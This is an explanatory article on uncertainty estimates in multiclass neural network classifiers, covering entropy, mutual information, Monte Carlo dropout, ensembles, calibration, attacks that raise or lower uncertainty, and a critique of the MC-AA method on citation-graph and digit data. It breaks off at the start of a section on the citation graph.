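# Monte Carlo methods and data poisoning against the uncertainty estimates of multiclass neural networks

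## What is a classifier's uncertainty estimate, and how can it be wrong when the accuracy is right?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a scanned digit, and outputs one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers also output a predictive uncertainty, a number attached to each prediction that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. People mostly want this number to help them decide which predictions to check. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the uncertain ones to a human. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe a diagnostic network that hands over to doctors when its confidence is low.

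Suppose the post office's network reads the zip codes on 1,000 letters and gets 900 right. A clerk checks the 170 letters whose uncertainty is above the office's threshold and catches 80 that the network misread, so the other 20 misread letters leave the building. If somebody lowers the uncertainty on 70 of those 80 letters to below the threshold, accuracy is still 90 per cent, but 90 misread letters leave the building and the clerk checks only 100. If somebody instead raises the uncertainty on 500 correctly read letters from below the threshold to above it, accuracy is again 90 per cent, but the clerk has to check 670 letters.

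### Entropy and mutual information

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the largest p(k), and that largest value often serves as the network's confidence. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three scores by 4 raises the top probability to 0.98, and dividing them by 4 lowers it to 0.42. The first class stays the most probable in each case, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident networks, divides all scores by one number chosen on held-out data. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, this leaves accuracy unchanged. An attacker can also rescale the scores to make the confidence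 wrong without affecting accuracy.

A high softmax value is also weak evidence that the network was trained on anything like the input. In an idealised two-class example from Gal and Ghahramani, a point far from all the training data gets a probability of 1 because the learned function keeps rising outside the region covered by that data.

Entropy summarises the whole set of probabilities instead of only the largest:

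H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. For three classes, the maximum is 1.10 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

High entropy can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a handwritten 5 that could also be the letter S. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when someone who has never studied mushrooms must judge from its looks whether one is poisonous. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the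 split a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives.

A single prediction is not enough to separate the two kinds. Suppose that we have T predictions for the same input x, each from a different setting wₜ of the network's weights. Their average is

p̄(k | x) = (1/T) Σₜ p(k | x, wₜ)

and the mutual information is the entropy of this averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions:

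MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Suppose two versions of a network give an input the three-class probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). Their mean is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), which has an entropy of 0.856 nats. The individual predictions have entropies of 0.394 and 0.518, or 0.456 on average, so the mutual information is about 0.40 nats. If both versions instead predicted (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), the mean, its entropy and the predicted class would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero because the average individual entropy would also be 0.856. The versions strongly favour different classes in the first case, while in the second they both give the same two classes nearly equal probability.

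*DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) explains mutual information as how much we would learn about the weights if we were given the input's true label. We would learn little if the training data had already provided that information. This is why mutual information is usually used to measure epistemic uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual predictions to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

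An attacker who could turn the example's first pair of predictions into the second would remove all the mutual information without changing the averaged probabilities, so neither an accuracy test nor an entropy monitor would detect the attack. Mutual information is only partly protected from attacks on the entropy. It can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, as *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) points out, so an attack that pushes the entropy close to zero also pushes the mutual information close to zero.

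Mutual information can also mislead when there is no attacker. If each individual prediction is spread across several classes, mutual information stays low even when the predictions favour different classes. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) favour different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.07 nats. Gillis and Trappenberg review this criticism and alternatives that compare predictions pair by pair, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of predictions. Most work on attacks still uses entropy, mutual information or plain confidence.

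### Four ways to obtain the estimate

**Bayesian neural networks** are where the averaged prediction comes from. Instead of one best setting of the weights w, a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over settings. It starts from a prior, and the training data D turn the prior into a posterior p(w | D). The prediction for an input x is then an average over every possible setting, with the posterior as the weighting:

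p(k | x, D) = ∫ p(k | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of realistic size. Monte Carlo methods replace it with an average over a limited number of random draws of w, which is the formula for p̄ above. Drawing from the posterior is itself difficult. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and draws from that. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) runs a random process whose samples follow the true posterior in the long run, but it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than ensembles in benchmarks. They favour the explanation that the common variational approximations concentrate around one good solution, while the true posterior has many separate ones.

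**Monte Carlo dropout** approximates the same average with less computation. Dropout was introduced as a training technique that reduces overfitting by disabling a random subset of the network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on after training. They run the same input through the network T times, disabling a new random subset each time, then average the outputs and use their spread to estimate the uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no modification. They demonstrated the method by rotating an image of the digit 1 through twelve positions and running each image 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7, and the outputs for the two classified as 5 varied widely. A user who saw only the class would not have known that the 5 was uncertain. The method's weakness is that all the passes use variations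 of one trained network. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, and that the dropout rate affects the size of the estimate.

**Deep ensembles** get their variety by training several networks from scratch. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five networks by default and averages their probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different random order. Networks with different starting weights tend to reach quite different solutions, which is the usual explanation for why ensembles do well. Five networks take five times the computation of one, in both training and prediction. Every network trains on the entire dataset, because the researchers found that giving each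 one a random resample made results worse. A corrupted training record therefore reaches all five networks, which differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

**Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ)** needs neither sampling nor several networks. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, remove the softmax layer and give each class k a centre eₖ, a point in the space of learned features that follows the running average of that class's training examples. For an input x with features f(x), the score for class k is

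Kₖ = exp( −‖Wₖ f(x) − eₖ‖² / (2nσ²) )

where Wₖ is a learned matrix, n is the length of the centre vector and σ sets the scale of distance. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the uncertainty is the distance to that nearest centre. If the squared distance divided by n equals σ², the score is 0.61; if it equals 9σ², the score is 0.01. Softmax probabilities must add up to one, but these scores need not, so all of them can be low at once. That is the desired result for an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input of a kind absent from the training data. Training also includes a penalty that keeps the scores sensitive to changes in the input, because otherwise the network may map very different inputs to the same features.

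DUQ needs little computation because it uses a single pass, but it has no formal way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, until its penalty was replaced and its settings were carefully tuned. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues obtained better epistemic estimates than DUQ's from an ordinary softmax network by regularising its features and measuring how densely the training data fill the region around an input. DUQ appears here mainly because later experiments compare other methods with it.

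How much the elaborate methods help depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many of them on ImageNet in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at setting aside the most uncertain inputs and classifying the rest accurately, but deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting photographs of a very different kind from the training data. The post office's task is closer to the first of these, so plain softmax confidence is a serious option there, and an attack on it matters as much as an attack on the sampling methods.

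### How to tell whether the estimate is any good

No dataset comes with the correct uncertainty for each input, so researchers can only check the estimates in bulk. One check is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct predictions. If a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort n predictions by confidence into bins B₁, B₂ and so on, and compare the share of correct predictions in each bin, acc, with the average confidence, conf:

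ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In the example, the calibration error is zero. If someone raises all 100 confidences to 0.99, the same 80 predictions are still right, but the calibration error becomes 0.19.

A network's accuracy can improve while its calibration worsens, even without an attack. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that, during part of the training, its test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its probabilities got worse, as measured by how much probability it gave to the true labels. Their main finding, that modern networks are poorly calibrated, is now partly out of date, since Gillis and Trappenberg report that more recent architectures are often better calibrated from the start.

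With an attacker the gap can be almost total. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, work out the worst case for a classifier with K classes and accuracy q whose predicted labels must not change. The attacker gives every wrong prediction a confidence of 1, so those predictions contribute a gap of 1 each. Every correct prediction gets the lowest confidence that still lets its class win, which is about 1/K, and contributes a gap of 1 − 1/K. The total is

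(1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

With ten classes and 90 per cent accuracy, the theoretical maximum ECE is 0.91. High accuracy by itself therefore puts almost no limit on how bad the confidences can be, although a real attacker with a limited budget will fall short of this maximum.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a low value does not guarantee that the estimate is useful. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time and assigns every input a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help the clerk choose which letters to open.

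Mobiny and colleagues proposed a check that is closer to the clerk's problem. It sets a threshold on the uncertainty and sorts predictions by whether they are correct and whether they are certain. The four resulting cells are named as in medical testing, with "positive" meaning uncertain. The counts are for the post office before anyone tampers with it.

| | Certain (below threshold) | Uncertain (at or above threshold) |
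|---|---|---|
| Correct | True negative: 810 | False positive: 90 |
| Incorrect | False negative: 20 | True positive: 80 |

The false negatives are the dangerous cell, since nobody reviews them. False positives only cost reviewing time. Several ratios follow from the table, and the two kinds of tampering described at the start move them in different ways:

| | Before | Uncertainty lowered on 70 misread letters | Uncertainty raised on 500 correctly read letters |
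|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of errors that are uncertain (true positive rate) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Share of correct predictions that are uncertain (false positive rate) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Share of certain predictions that are correct | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Share of all predictions in the two desirable cells | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

No single ratio is enough, because the value in the last row falls far more in the flooding case, even though more than four times as many misread letters get through in the other.

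These figures depend on where the threshold lies. To avoid choosing one, researchers move the threshold across its whole range and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation based adversarial attack in multi-class classification*, use this procedure to evaluate the Monte Carlo based adversarial attack (MC-AA), which is a way of measuring uncertainty despite its name. They describe the false positive rate as the probability that an uncertain prediction is correct, but the ratio they compute is the probability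 that a correct prediction is uncertain, as in the table here.

The AUC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it can be perfect even when every confidence is badly off. The ECE can also be zero when that order is useless. The raw value above which an input counts as uncertain can depend on the test set. Alarab and Prakoonwit rescale mutual information so that the lowest value in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With a threshold of 0.5 on that scale and raw values between 0 and 0.4, every input above 0.2 counts as uncertain. If one extra input has a value of 0.8, the cut-off moves to 0.4 and nearly every other input counts as certain. This would hardly change the AUC, but it would change the decisions of anyone who uses a fixed threshold on the rescaled values.

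### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can interfere with a classifier through poisoning or evasion. Poisoning means changing the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. It requires access before or during training, and its effects stay in the model. For example, Obadinma and colleagues summarise an attack by Zeng and others that creates a region of high confidence around chosen out-of-distribution inputs while keeping the original labels. Evasion leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input at prediction time, usually by an amount too small for a person to see. The attacker must repeat this for each input. Most published attacks on uncertainty are evasion attacks, and evidence about them does not automatically apply to poisoning, because a model that resists small changes to its inputs may still have learned from corrupted records.

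Either method can raise or lower uncertainty, and the two directions serve different aims. Raising uncertainty, which the literature calls an underconfidence attack, overloads the people or systems that handle doubtful cases. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data suffice for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises it for every patient causes many unnecessary further tests, and needs no medical knowledge or true labels to do so. Lowering uncertainty, called an overconfidence attack, lets through inputs that a person should have inspected. A more selective attacker raises uncertainty on correct predictions and lowers it on wrong ones, which produces the worst-case calibration error above but requires knowing which predictions are wrong.

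The attacks also target different estimates. In 2024, Ledda and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of attacks on epistemic uncertainty, which was their own. The other studies they knew of covered attacks on the outputs of single deterministic networks. So a result about "uncertainty" may concern only softmax confidence, and may not hold for the mutual information estimated by a sampling method.

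### When the inputs are nodes in a graph

The inputs so far have had no connections to each other. In node classification, the inputs are the nodes of a graph, and the classifier uses their connections to help assign each node a class. The standard test case is Cora, a graph of 2,708 academic publications joined by 5,429 citation links. Each publication belongs to one of seven subjects, and its features record which of 1,433 words it contains. The image experiments mostly use simpler data, such as MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9.

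A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. In one common design, which goes by the name GraphSAGE, a layer computes the new features of node i as

xᵢ′ = Θ₁ xᵢ + Θ₂ · (mean of xⱼ over all neighbours j of i)

where Θ₁ and Θ₂ are learned matrices. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is similar, but it treats the node as one of its own neighbours and gives less weight to links with highly connected nodes. With two such layers, the depth that Alarab and Prakoonwit use, a prediction depends on the neighbours of a node's neighbours as well.

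An attacker can therefore alter the uncertainty for a publication without editing the publication itself. If a word is absent from all of a node's neighbours and the attacker inserts it into one of them, the average for that word rises from 0 to 0.25 when the node has four neighbours, and from 0 to 1 when it has only one. Adding or deleting a citation also changes the average. Because the test nodes are in the same graph as the training nodes, one edit can affect both what the network learns and what it later receives as input, which makes poisoning harder to distinguish from evasion.

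The links between nodes matter for measuring uncertainty as well as for attacking it. Hofman and colleagues argue that graph networks need uncertainty estimates that account for the graph's structure. They illustrate this on a small synthetic graph, using two methods that pass uncertainty along the links in different ways. One gave high epistemic uncertainty to nodes near the boundaries between clusters, and all of its misclassifications fell in those regions. The other spread uncertainty more evenly and gave high values to most of one cluster, which would make it less useful for deciding which nodes to check.

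## Does the Monte Carlo based adversarial attack poison a network or measure its uncertainty?

The Monte Carlo based adversarial attack (MC-AA) measures a network's uncertainty. Alarab and Prakoonwit introduced it in 2021 for two-class problems and extended it to many classes in 2022. Both versions leave the training data and the trained weights unchanged, so neither poisons the network. The network's owner moves a test input a little way towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and a little way back. If the class probabilities vary widely along the way, the input counts as uncertain.

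The name "Monte Carlo based adversarial attack" (MC-AA) is misleading in two ways. The method perturbs inputs with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is an evasion attack, but does so for the benefit of the network's owner. It also averages several outputs, as Monte Carlo dropout does, but without random sampling.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed FGSM as a cheap way to make a network misclassify an input. Let J(x, y) be the loss for input x and label y, which is large when the network gives y a low probability. The attacker replaces x with

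x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ J is the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount ε.

If a score is a weighted sum of n features and the weights have an average magnitude of m, FGSM's small changes add up to a change of εmn in the score. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of equal magnitude, they typically change the score by only εm√n, which is 28 times smaller for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Random perturbations of this size would barely move most outputs, which is a good reason for MC-AA to use the gradient's direction instead.

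With ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9 per cent of the MNIST test images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. So if the largest perturbation in MC-AA is too large, almost every input crosses the decision boundary and the uncertainties no longer separate good predictions from bad ones. Alarab and Prakoonwit tuned this maximum by experiment and settled on 0.15 for the Cora citation graph and 0.2 for MNIST. Their MNIST pixels ran from −1 to 1, so 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

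### The algorithm

For one input x, MC-AA works as follows:

1. Fix a label y. With two classes either label will do, and with more than two the label is the class that the network predicts.
2. Compute the sign of the loss gradient at x for that label.
3. Choose evenly spaced sizes εᵢ from −ε_max to +ε_max, and for each one form the input xᵢ = x + εᵢ · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).
4. Run every xᵢ through the unchanged network and average the resulting class probabilities.
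5. Compute the mutual information of the outputs.

Positive sizes raise the loss and so push the input away from the chosen class, while negative sizes push it further into that class. The method does not use the true label, so it can score unlabelled inputs. It needs access to the network's gradients but works on networks without dropout.

With two classes, either label can be used because switching it reverses the sign of the gradient in every feature. The perturbation sizes are symmetric around zero, so both labels produce the same set of perturbed inputs in opposite order. With three or more classes, the choice of label matters because different labels can give different directions.

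Because the perturbation sizes form a fixed grid, running MC-AA twice on the same network and input gives the same answer. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes* (2017) also combines Monte Carlo methods with FGSM, but its sampling is random and it uses FGSM as an attack. It adapts FGSM to Bayesian neural networks through Monte Carlo sampling, then studies how the attack changes their uncertainty.

Anyone who reimplements MC-AA has to settle two details. For Cora, Alarab and Prakoonwit give a step of 0.03 and ten outputs, but going from −0.15 to 0.15 in steps of 0.03 takes eleven. Dropping one end makes the grid slightly asymmetric, with an average 0.015 away from zero. For MNIST, they clip the perturbed pixels to the allowed range. A background pixel already at −1 can become brighter but not darker, so only one of the two directions changes it. The forward and backward changes are therefore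 not equal and opposite, which would also break the symmetry that makes the label arbitrary with two classes.

### A worked example

Take a network with one input feature x that gives class 1 the probability sigmoid(10x), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The decision boundary is at x = 0. With three perturbations, −0.15, 0 and +0.15, two inputs come out like this:

| Input | Probability after −0.15 | Unchanged | After +0.15 | Average | Mutual information (nats) |
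|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.02 | 0.214 | 0.550 | 0.846 | 0.537 | 0.144 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.006 |

The first input crosses the boundary and gets about 24 times as much mutual information as the second, which stays in class 1 throughout.

The inputs x = −0.02 and x = 0.02 get the same mutual information. If both belong to class 1, the network is wrong about one and right about the other, but MC-AA doesn't distinguish between them. It flags inputs near the boundary as uncertain, even when the predictions are correct. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022), in *Graph-Based LSTM for Anti-money Laundering*, acknowledge that more correct predictions become uncertain but say this does not affect the model's performance. That is true of its accuracy, but anyone reviewing the uncertain predictions would have more to check.

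MC-AA has a different weakness on inputs far from the training data. Suppose all the training inputs lay between −1 and 1 and the network receives x = 5. All three probabilities are then indistinguishable from 1 and the mutual information is practically zero, so MC-AA treats the input as certain, just as softmax confidence does.

The link with softmax confidence goes further. For small perturbations and two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, a standard approximation gives

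MI ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · v

where v is the average squared change in the score difference between the classes. In a linear model v is the same for every input. The mutual information then depends only on p, and it ranks inputs exactly as the network's ordinary confidence does. MC-AA can only do better than confidence if the network is nonlinear, so that the same perturbation changes the score more for some inputs than for others. A comparison with the plain confidence of a single network would show how much this contributes. Alarab and Prakoonwit compared MC-AA with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and DUQ, but not with plain confidence.

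### Why many classes cause trouble

With two classes, an input has only one boundary to cross, but with seven, as in Cora, it could move towards any of six other classes and should move towards the one that is easiest to reach. Alarab and Prakoonwit ran MC-AA on six kinds of graph neural network and found that it did poorly with one of them, LEConv. They explain that a perturbed input may be unable to leave its predicted class because the sign function discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components. They suggest replacing the sign function in future work.

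The following derivation, which is not theirs, suggests that the main trouble lies elsewhere. Take a softmax classifier in which the score of class j is wⱼ · x + bⱼ. The loss for the predicted class y is −ln p_y, and its gradient is

∇ₓ J = Σⱼ pⱼ (wⱼ − w_y)

where the sum runs over the rival classes. Each term is the direction that favours one rival, weighted by that rival's probability.

With one rival class, the sum has one term, whose sign is sign(wⱼ − w_y). Moving each feature by ε in that direction closes the gap between the two scores more than any other change of at most ε per feature. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point for two-class logistic regression, where FGSM is exact. They also observe that with more classes a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights.

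Suppose there are two features and two equally likely rivals, whose weight differences from the predicted class are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The terms add up to a multiple of (1, 1), so FGSM raises both features, and each rival gains 2 − 1 = 1 on the predicted class per unit of perturbation. If the first rival were the only one, FGSM would raise the first feature and lower the second, and that rival would gain 2 + 1 = 3.

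The direction of the perturbation can determine whether the input crosses a boundary. Suppose the predicted class leads both rivals by 0.3 and the largest perturbation is 0.15. Moving along (1, 1) reduces the lead to 0.15, so the prediction doesn't change. Moving along (1, −1) puts the first rival ahead by 0.15. With perturbations of −0.15, 0 and +0.15, the mutual information is about 0.002 nats along the first direction and 0.038 along the second. MC-AA gives the input almost no uncertainty along the first direction because it moves the input between the two nearby boundaries.

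Dropping the sign function would not help here because the full gradient also points along (1, 1). If perturbations have a fixed Euclidean length instead of a fixed maximum change per coordinate, each rival gains 0.71 per unit along the gradient, compared with 2.24 along the best direction for one rival. The shortfall is slightly worse than before.

Research on attacks supports the idea that a single loss can miss a reachable boundary. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) generated a million random linear classifiers, each with one input feature and three classes. They attacked each classifier by gradient ascent on a loss shared by all rival classes, starting from two random points. When a misclassification was possible, this attack found one 96.16 per cent of the time, but only 92.39 per cent of the time when just one rival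 class was within reach. Targeting each rival in turn always succeeded. The researchers prove that this must work for any linear model if the set of allowed perturbations is convex and each rival is targeted at least once, but the guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

Their failures differ somewhat from the one above. With one feature there are only two directions, and MC-AA steps in both, so its backward steps would cover the side the attack missed. With two or more features, some directions are neither forward nor backward. In the example with two rivals, the backward steps follow (−1, −1) and only increase the predicted class's lead.

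*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the network by a linear model near the input, finds the rival class with the nearest boundary, and steps towards that boundary alone instead of adding the rivals together. The paper also reports that on some datasets FGSM could not make every input change class, even with a very large ε. Conflicting rivals or curved boundaries could explain that result.

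None of this establishes what went wrong with LEConv. MC-AA did reasonably well on the other five graph networks, which faced the same seven classes, and on the ten digits of MNIST, so the number of classes is not enough to cause a failure. In the derivation, the problem depends on whether several rivals are about equally likely. In the example with weight differences of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the conflict disappears as soon as one rival is more than twice as likely as the other, because the sign of the sum is then the best direction for the likelier one. A badly written 4 may have only the 9 as a serious rival, while a paper on the border of several research fields may have more. Alarab and Prakoonwit did not measure how often rivals conflicted in LEConv, and they say it is not known when MC-AA works well with many classes.

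### One class against the rest

Alarab and Prakoonwit fixed the LEConv failure by turning the seven-class problem into a two-class one. They kept class 4, which had the most errors, relabelled all the other publications "not class 4", and retrained the network. MC-AA then did better than the three methods they compared it with, reaching an AUC of 0.889. The relabelling changes training labels, but it is not poisoning, because the owner does it openly to train a different classifier.

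In a linear model, this works because the retrained classifier has only one competing class, "the rest", so the gradient has one term. The sign of that gradient gives the most efficient direction across the only decision boundary, and terms for different competing classes can no longer push the input in opposing directions.

The network has to be retrained because adding up the rivals' probabilities in the original network would not change the gradient of the loss −ln p_y, which depends only on the probability of the predicted class. For a deep network, even retraining does not guarantee an improvement. If the retrained network learned exactly the same probability for class 4, MC-AA would move an input predicted as class 4 along the same line as before. Any improvement for such inputs has to come from the retrained network learning a different function or from the change in the task. For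 example, assigning a class 3 publication to class 2 is an error in the seven-class task, but "not class 4" is correct for it in the two-class version.

The two-class network also has a narrower task, which is to decide whether a publication belongs to class 4. Covering all seven subjects would take seven such networks and a rule for combining their uncertainties. Alarab and Prakoonwit say that the other classes could be treated the same way, but they trained only this network. It would take less computation to keep the seven-class network and compute a separate direction for each of the six rival classes, as Gowal and colleagues do in their attack. The linear analysis supports this approach, but Alarab and Prakoonwit did not try it.

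### Is MC-AA Bayesian?

Mutual information in a Bayesian neural network is computed by sampling weights from the posterior, whereas MC-AA keeps the weights fixed and varies the input. The 2021 version of MC-AA was nevertheless claimed to be equivalent to a Bayesian model, on the argument that changing the inputs can substitute for changing the weights.

This is partly right, because the first layer multiplies each feature by a weight. Raising the feature by 10 per cent has the same effect on the product as raising the weight by 10 per cent. The equivalence therefore holds only when inputs and weights change by the same proportion. But FGSM changes each feature by the same absolute amount, so the relative change depends on the feature's size.

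When a feature is zero, its relative change is undefined. Changing its weight has no effect because the product stays at zero, so no weight can reproduce the effect of changing the feature from 0 to 0.15. In Cora, most word features are zero for any one publication.

The second problem is that the implied distribution of weights changes with the input. In the one-feature example the weight is 10. For x = 0.5, the three perturbed inputs have the same effect as keeping x fixed and using weights of 7, 10 and 13. For x = 0.02, the equivalent weights are −65, 10 and 85. A posterior depends on the training data and the prior, so it must be the same for every input the network later receives. Here the spread of weights implies that the weight is known fairly well when x = 0.5, but that even its sign is uncertain when x = 0.02.

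In their later paper on Bitcoin, Alarab and Prakoonwit again call MC-AA a Bayesian approximation and define the posterior in the usual way, from the training data alone. They support MC-AA with a first-order expansion. If the perturbations are small, the network's output changes almost linearly, so the forward and backward changes cancel and the average output is about the same as the output for the unchanged input. The table above roughly agrees, with an average of 0.537 against an unchanged value of 0.550. But this shows only that the average approximates the ordinary prediction of one network, not that it approximates the prediction a Bayesian model would get by averaging over the posterior, which can be quite different.

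More training data would normally narrow a posterior, but it does not change the range of perturbation sizes in MC-AA, which the user chooses. Extra data affect the result only by changing the trained function. The mutual information from MC-AA is therefore better understood as a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to one particular change in the input. It uses the same formula as the epistemic uncertainty of a Bayesian network, but it mostly detects closeness to a boundary, where classes overlap, and by the usual definitions that is nearer to aleatoric uncertainty.

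An adversarial search over a network's weights can serve a Bayesian purpose. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) describes QUAM, a method that searches for alternative models, aiming at important regions of the posterior that other methods miss. The search has to start again for each test input, though it explores the same posterior each time. Repeating it takes a lot of computation, and the researchers restricted the search to the network's last layer for the ImageNet experiments.

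MC-AA can be useful without the Bayesian interpretation. If wrong predictions tend to lie near decision boundaries, an estimate of closeness to a boundary will flag many of them, and experiments can measure how many.

### The tests with two classes

The first tests, in 2021, used two-class data from the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains and ordinary neural networks, which do not use the links between records. The Bitcoin data came from the company Elliptic, which labels transactions as licit or illicit. The networks classified unmodified test records, and the tests measured whether MC-AA gave higher uncertainty to the records they got wrong. MC-AA reached an AUC of 0.80 on Bitcoin and 0.88 on Ethereum, higher than the other recent methods in the comparison.

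These are useful results for a simple method, but they come from untampered data, so they don't show whether MC-AA would still work if an attacker had poisoned the training records or altered the inputs first. In a follow-up, *Uncertainty estimation-based adversarial attacks*, Alarab and Prakoonwit applied MC-AA to graph neural networks on the Elliptic data and on a graph from GitHub. Both were again two-class problems, and MC-AA again outperformed the other methods.

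A further test on the Elliptic data, this time of active learning, gave more mixed results. In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which unlabelled records people should label next. The graph contains 203,769 transactions, of which 21 per cent are labelled licit and 2 per cent illicit. Alarab and Prakoonwit hid all 29,894 labels in the earlier part of the data, then revealed 2,000 of them at random. They trained a network on these, used its uncertainties to choose which labels to reveal next, and repeated this until none were left. At each stage they measured accuracy on 16,670 later transactions.

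Four rules for turning the outputs of MC-AA or Monte Carlo dropout into a choice were each compared with choosing at random. The numbers are p-values from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test of the difference in accuracy, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Choose the records with the highest | MC-AA against random choice | Monte Carlo dropout against random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0009 | 0.0217 |
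| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.2552 | 0.309 |
| One minus the top average probability | 0.266 | 0.0071 |
| Standard deviation of the outputs | 0.5507 | 0.0112 |

MC-AA beat random choice with one of the four rules, and Monte Carlo dropout did so with three. When MC-AA used mutual information, a network trained on about 20 per cent of the labels matched one trained on all of them.

The failures with entropy and the top probability fit the first-order expansion. If the average output of MC-AA is nearly the same as the ordinary output, these two rules use little more than the network's plain confidence. The failure with standard deviation is harder to explain, because standard deviation, like mutual information, measures the spread of the outputs. For small perturbations of a linear two-class model, all four rules would select the same records.

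Chance may account for part of the difference. The test compares paired accuracies from successive stages of two learning curves. Each stage's training set contains all the earlier ones, so the pairs are not independent and the p-values are probably too small. Repeating the whole process with different random starts would better show how stable the ranking is.

In active learning, MC-AA affects what a network learns because it helps select the records that enter the training set. This isn't poisoning, because the records and their labels are genuine. But an attacker who could add records near a decision boundary to the unlabelled pool might get them chosen for training more often, which the Bitcoin experiment did not examine. In poisoning guided by posterior samples, the attacker instead uses random draws of a model's parameters to decide which training records to delete or copy.

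## What did the tests on a citation graph and on digit images show?

Alarab and Prakoonwit tested the multiclass version of MC-AA on the Cora citation graph and the MNIST digit images. On Cora, it was competitive with most of the networks they tried but did poorly with one. On MNIST, it reached an AUC of 0.98, higher than the scores for Monte Carlo dropout, DUQ and deep ensembles. As in the two-class tests, nobody had tampered with the data, so the experiments only measured whether wrong predictions got higher uncertainty than correct ones.

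### The citation graph

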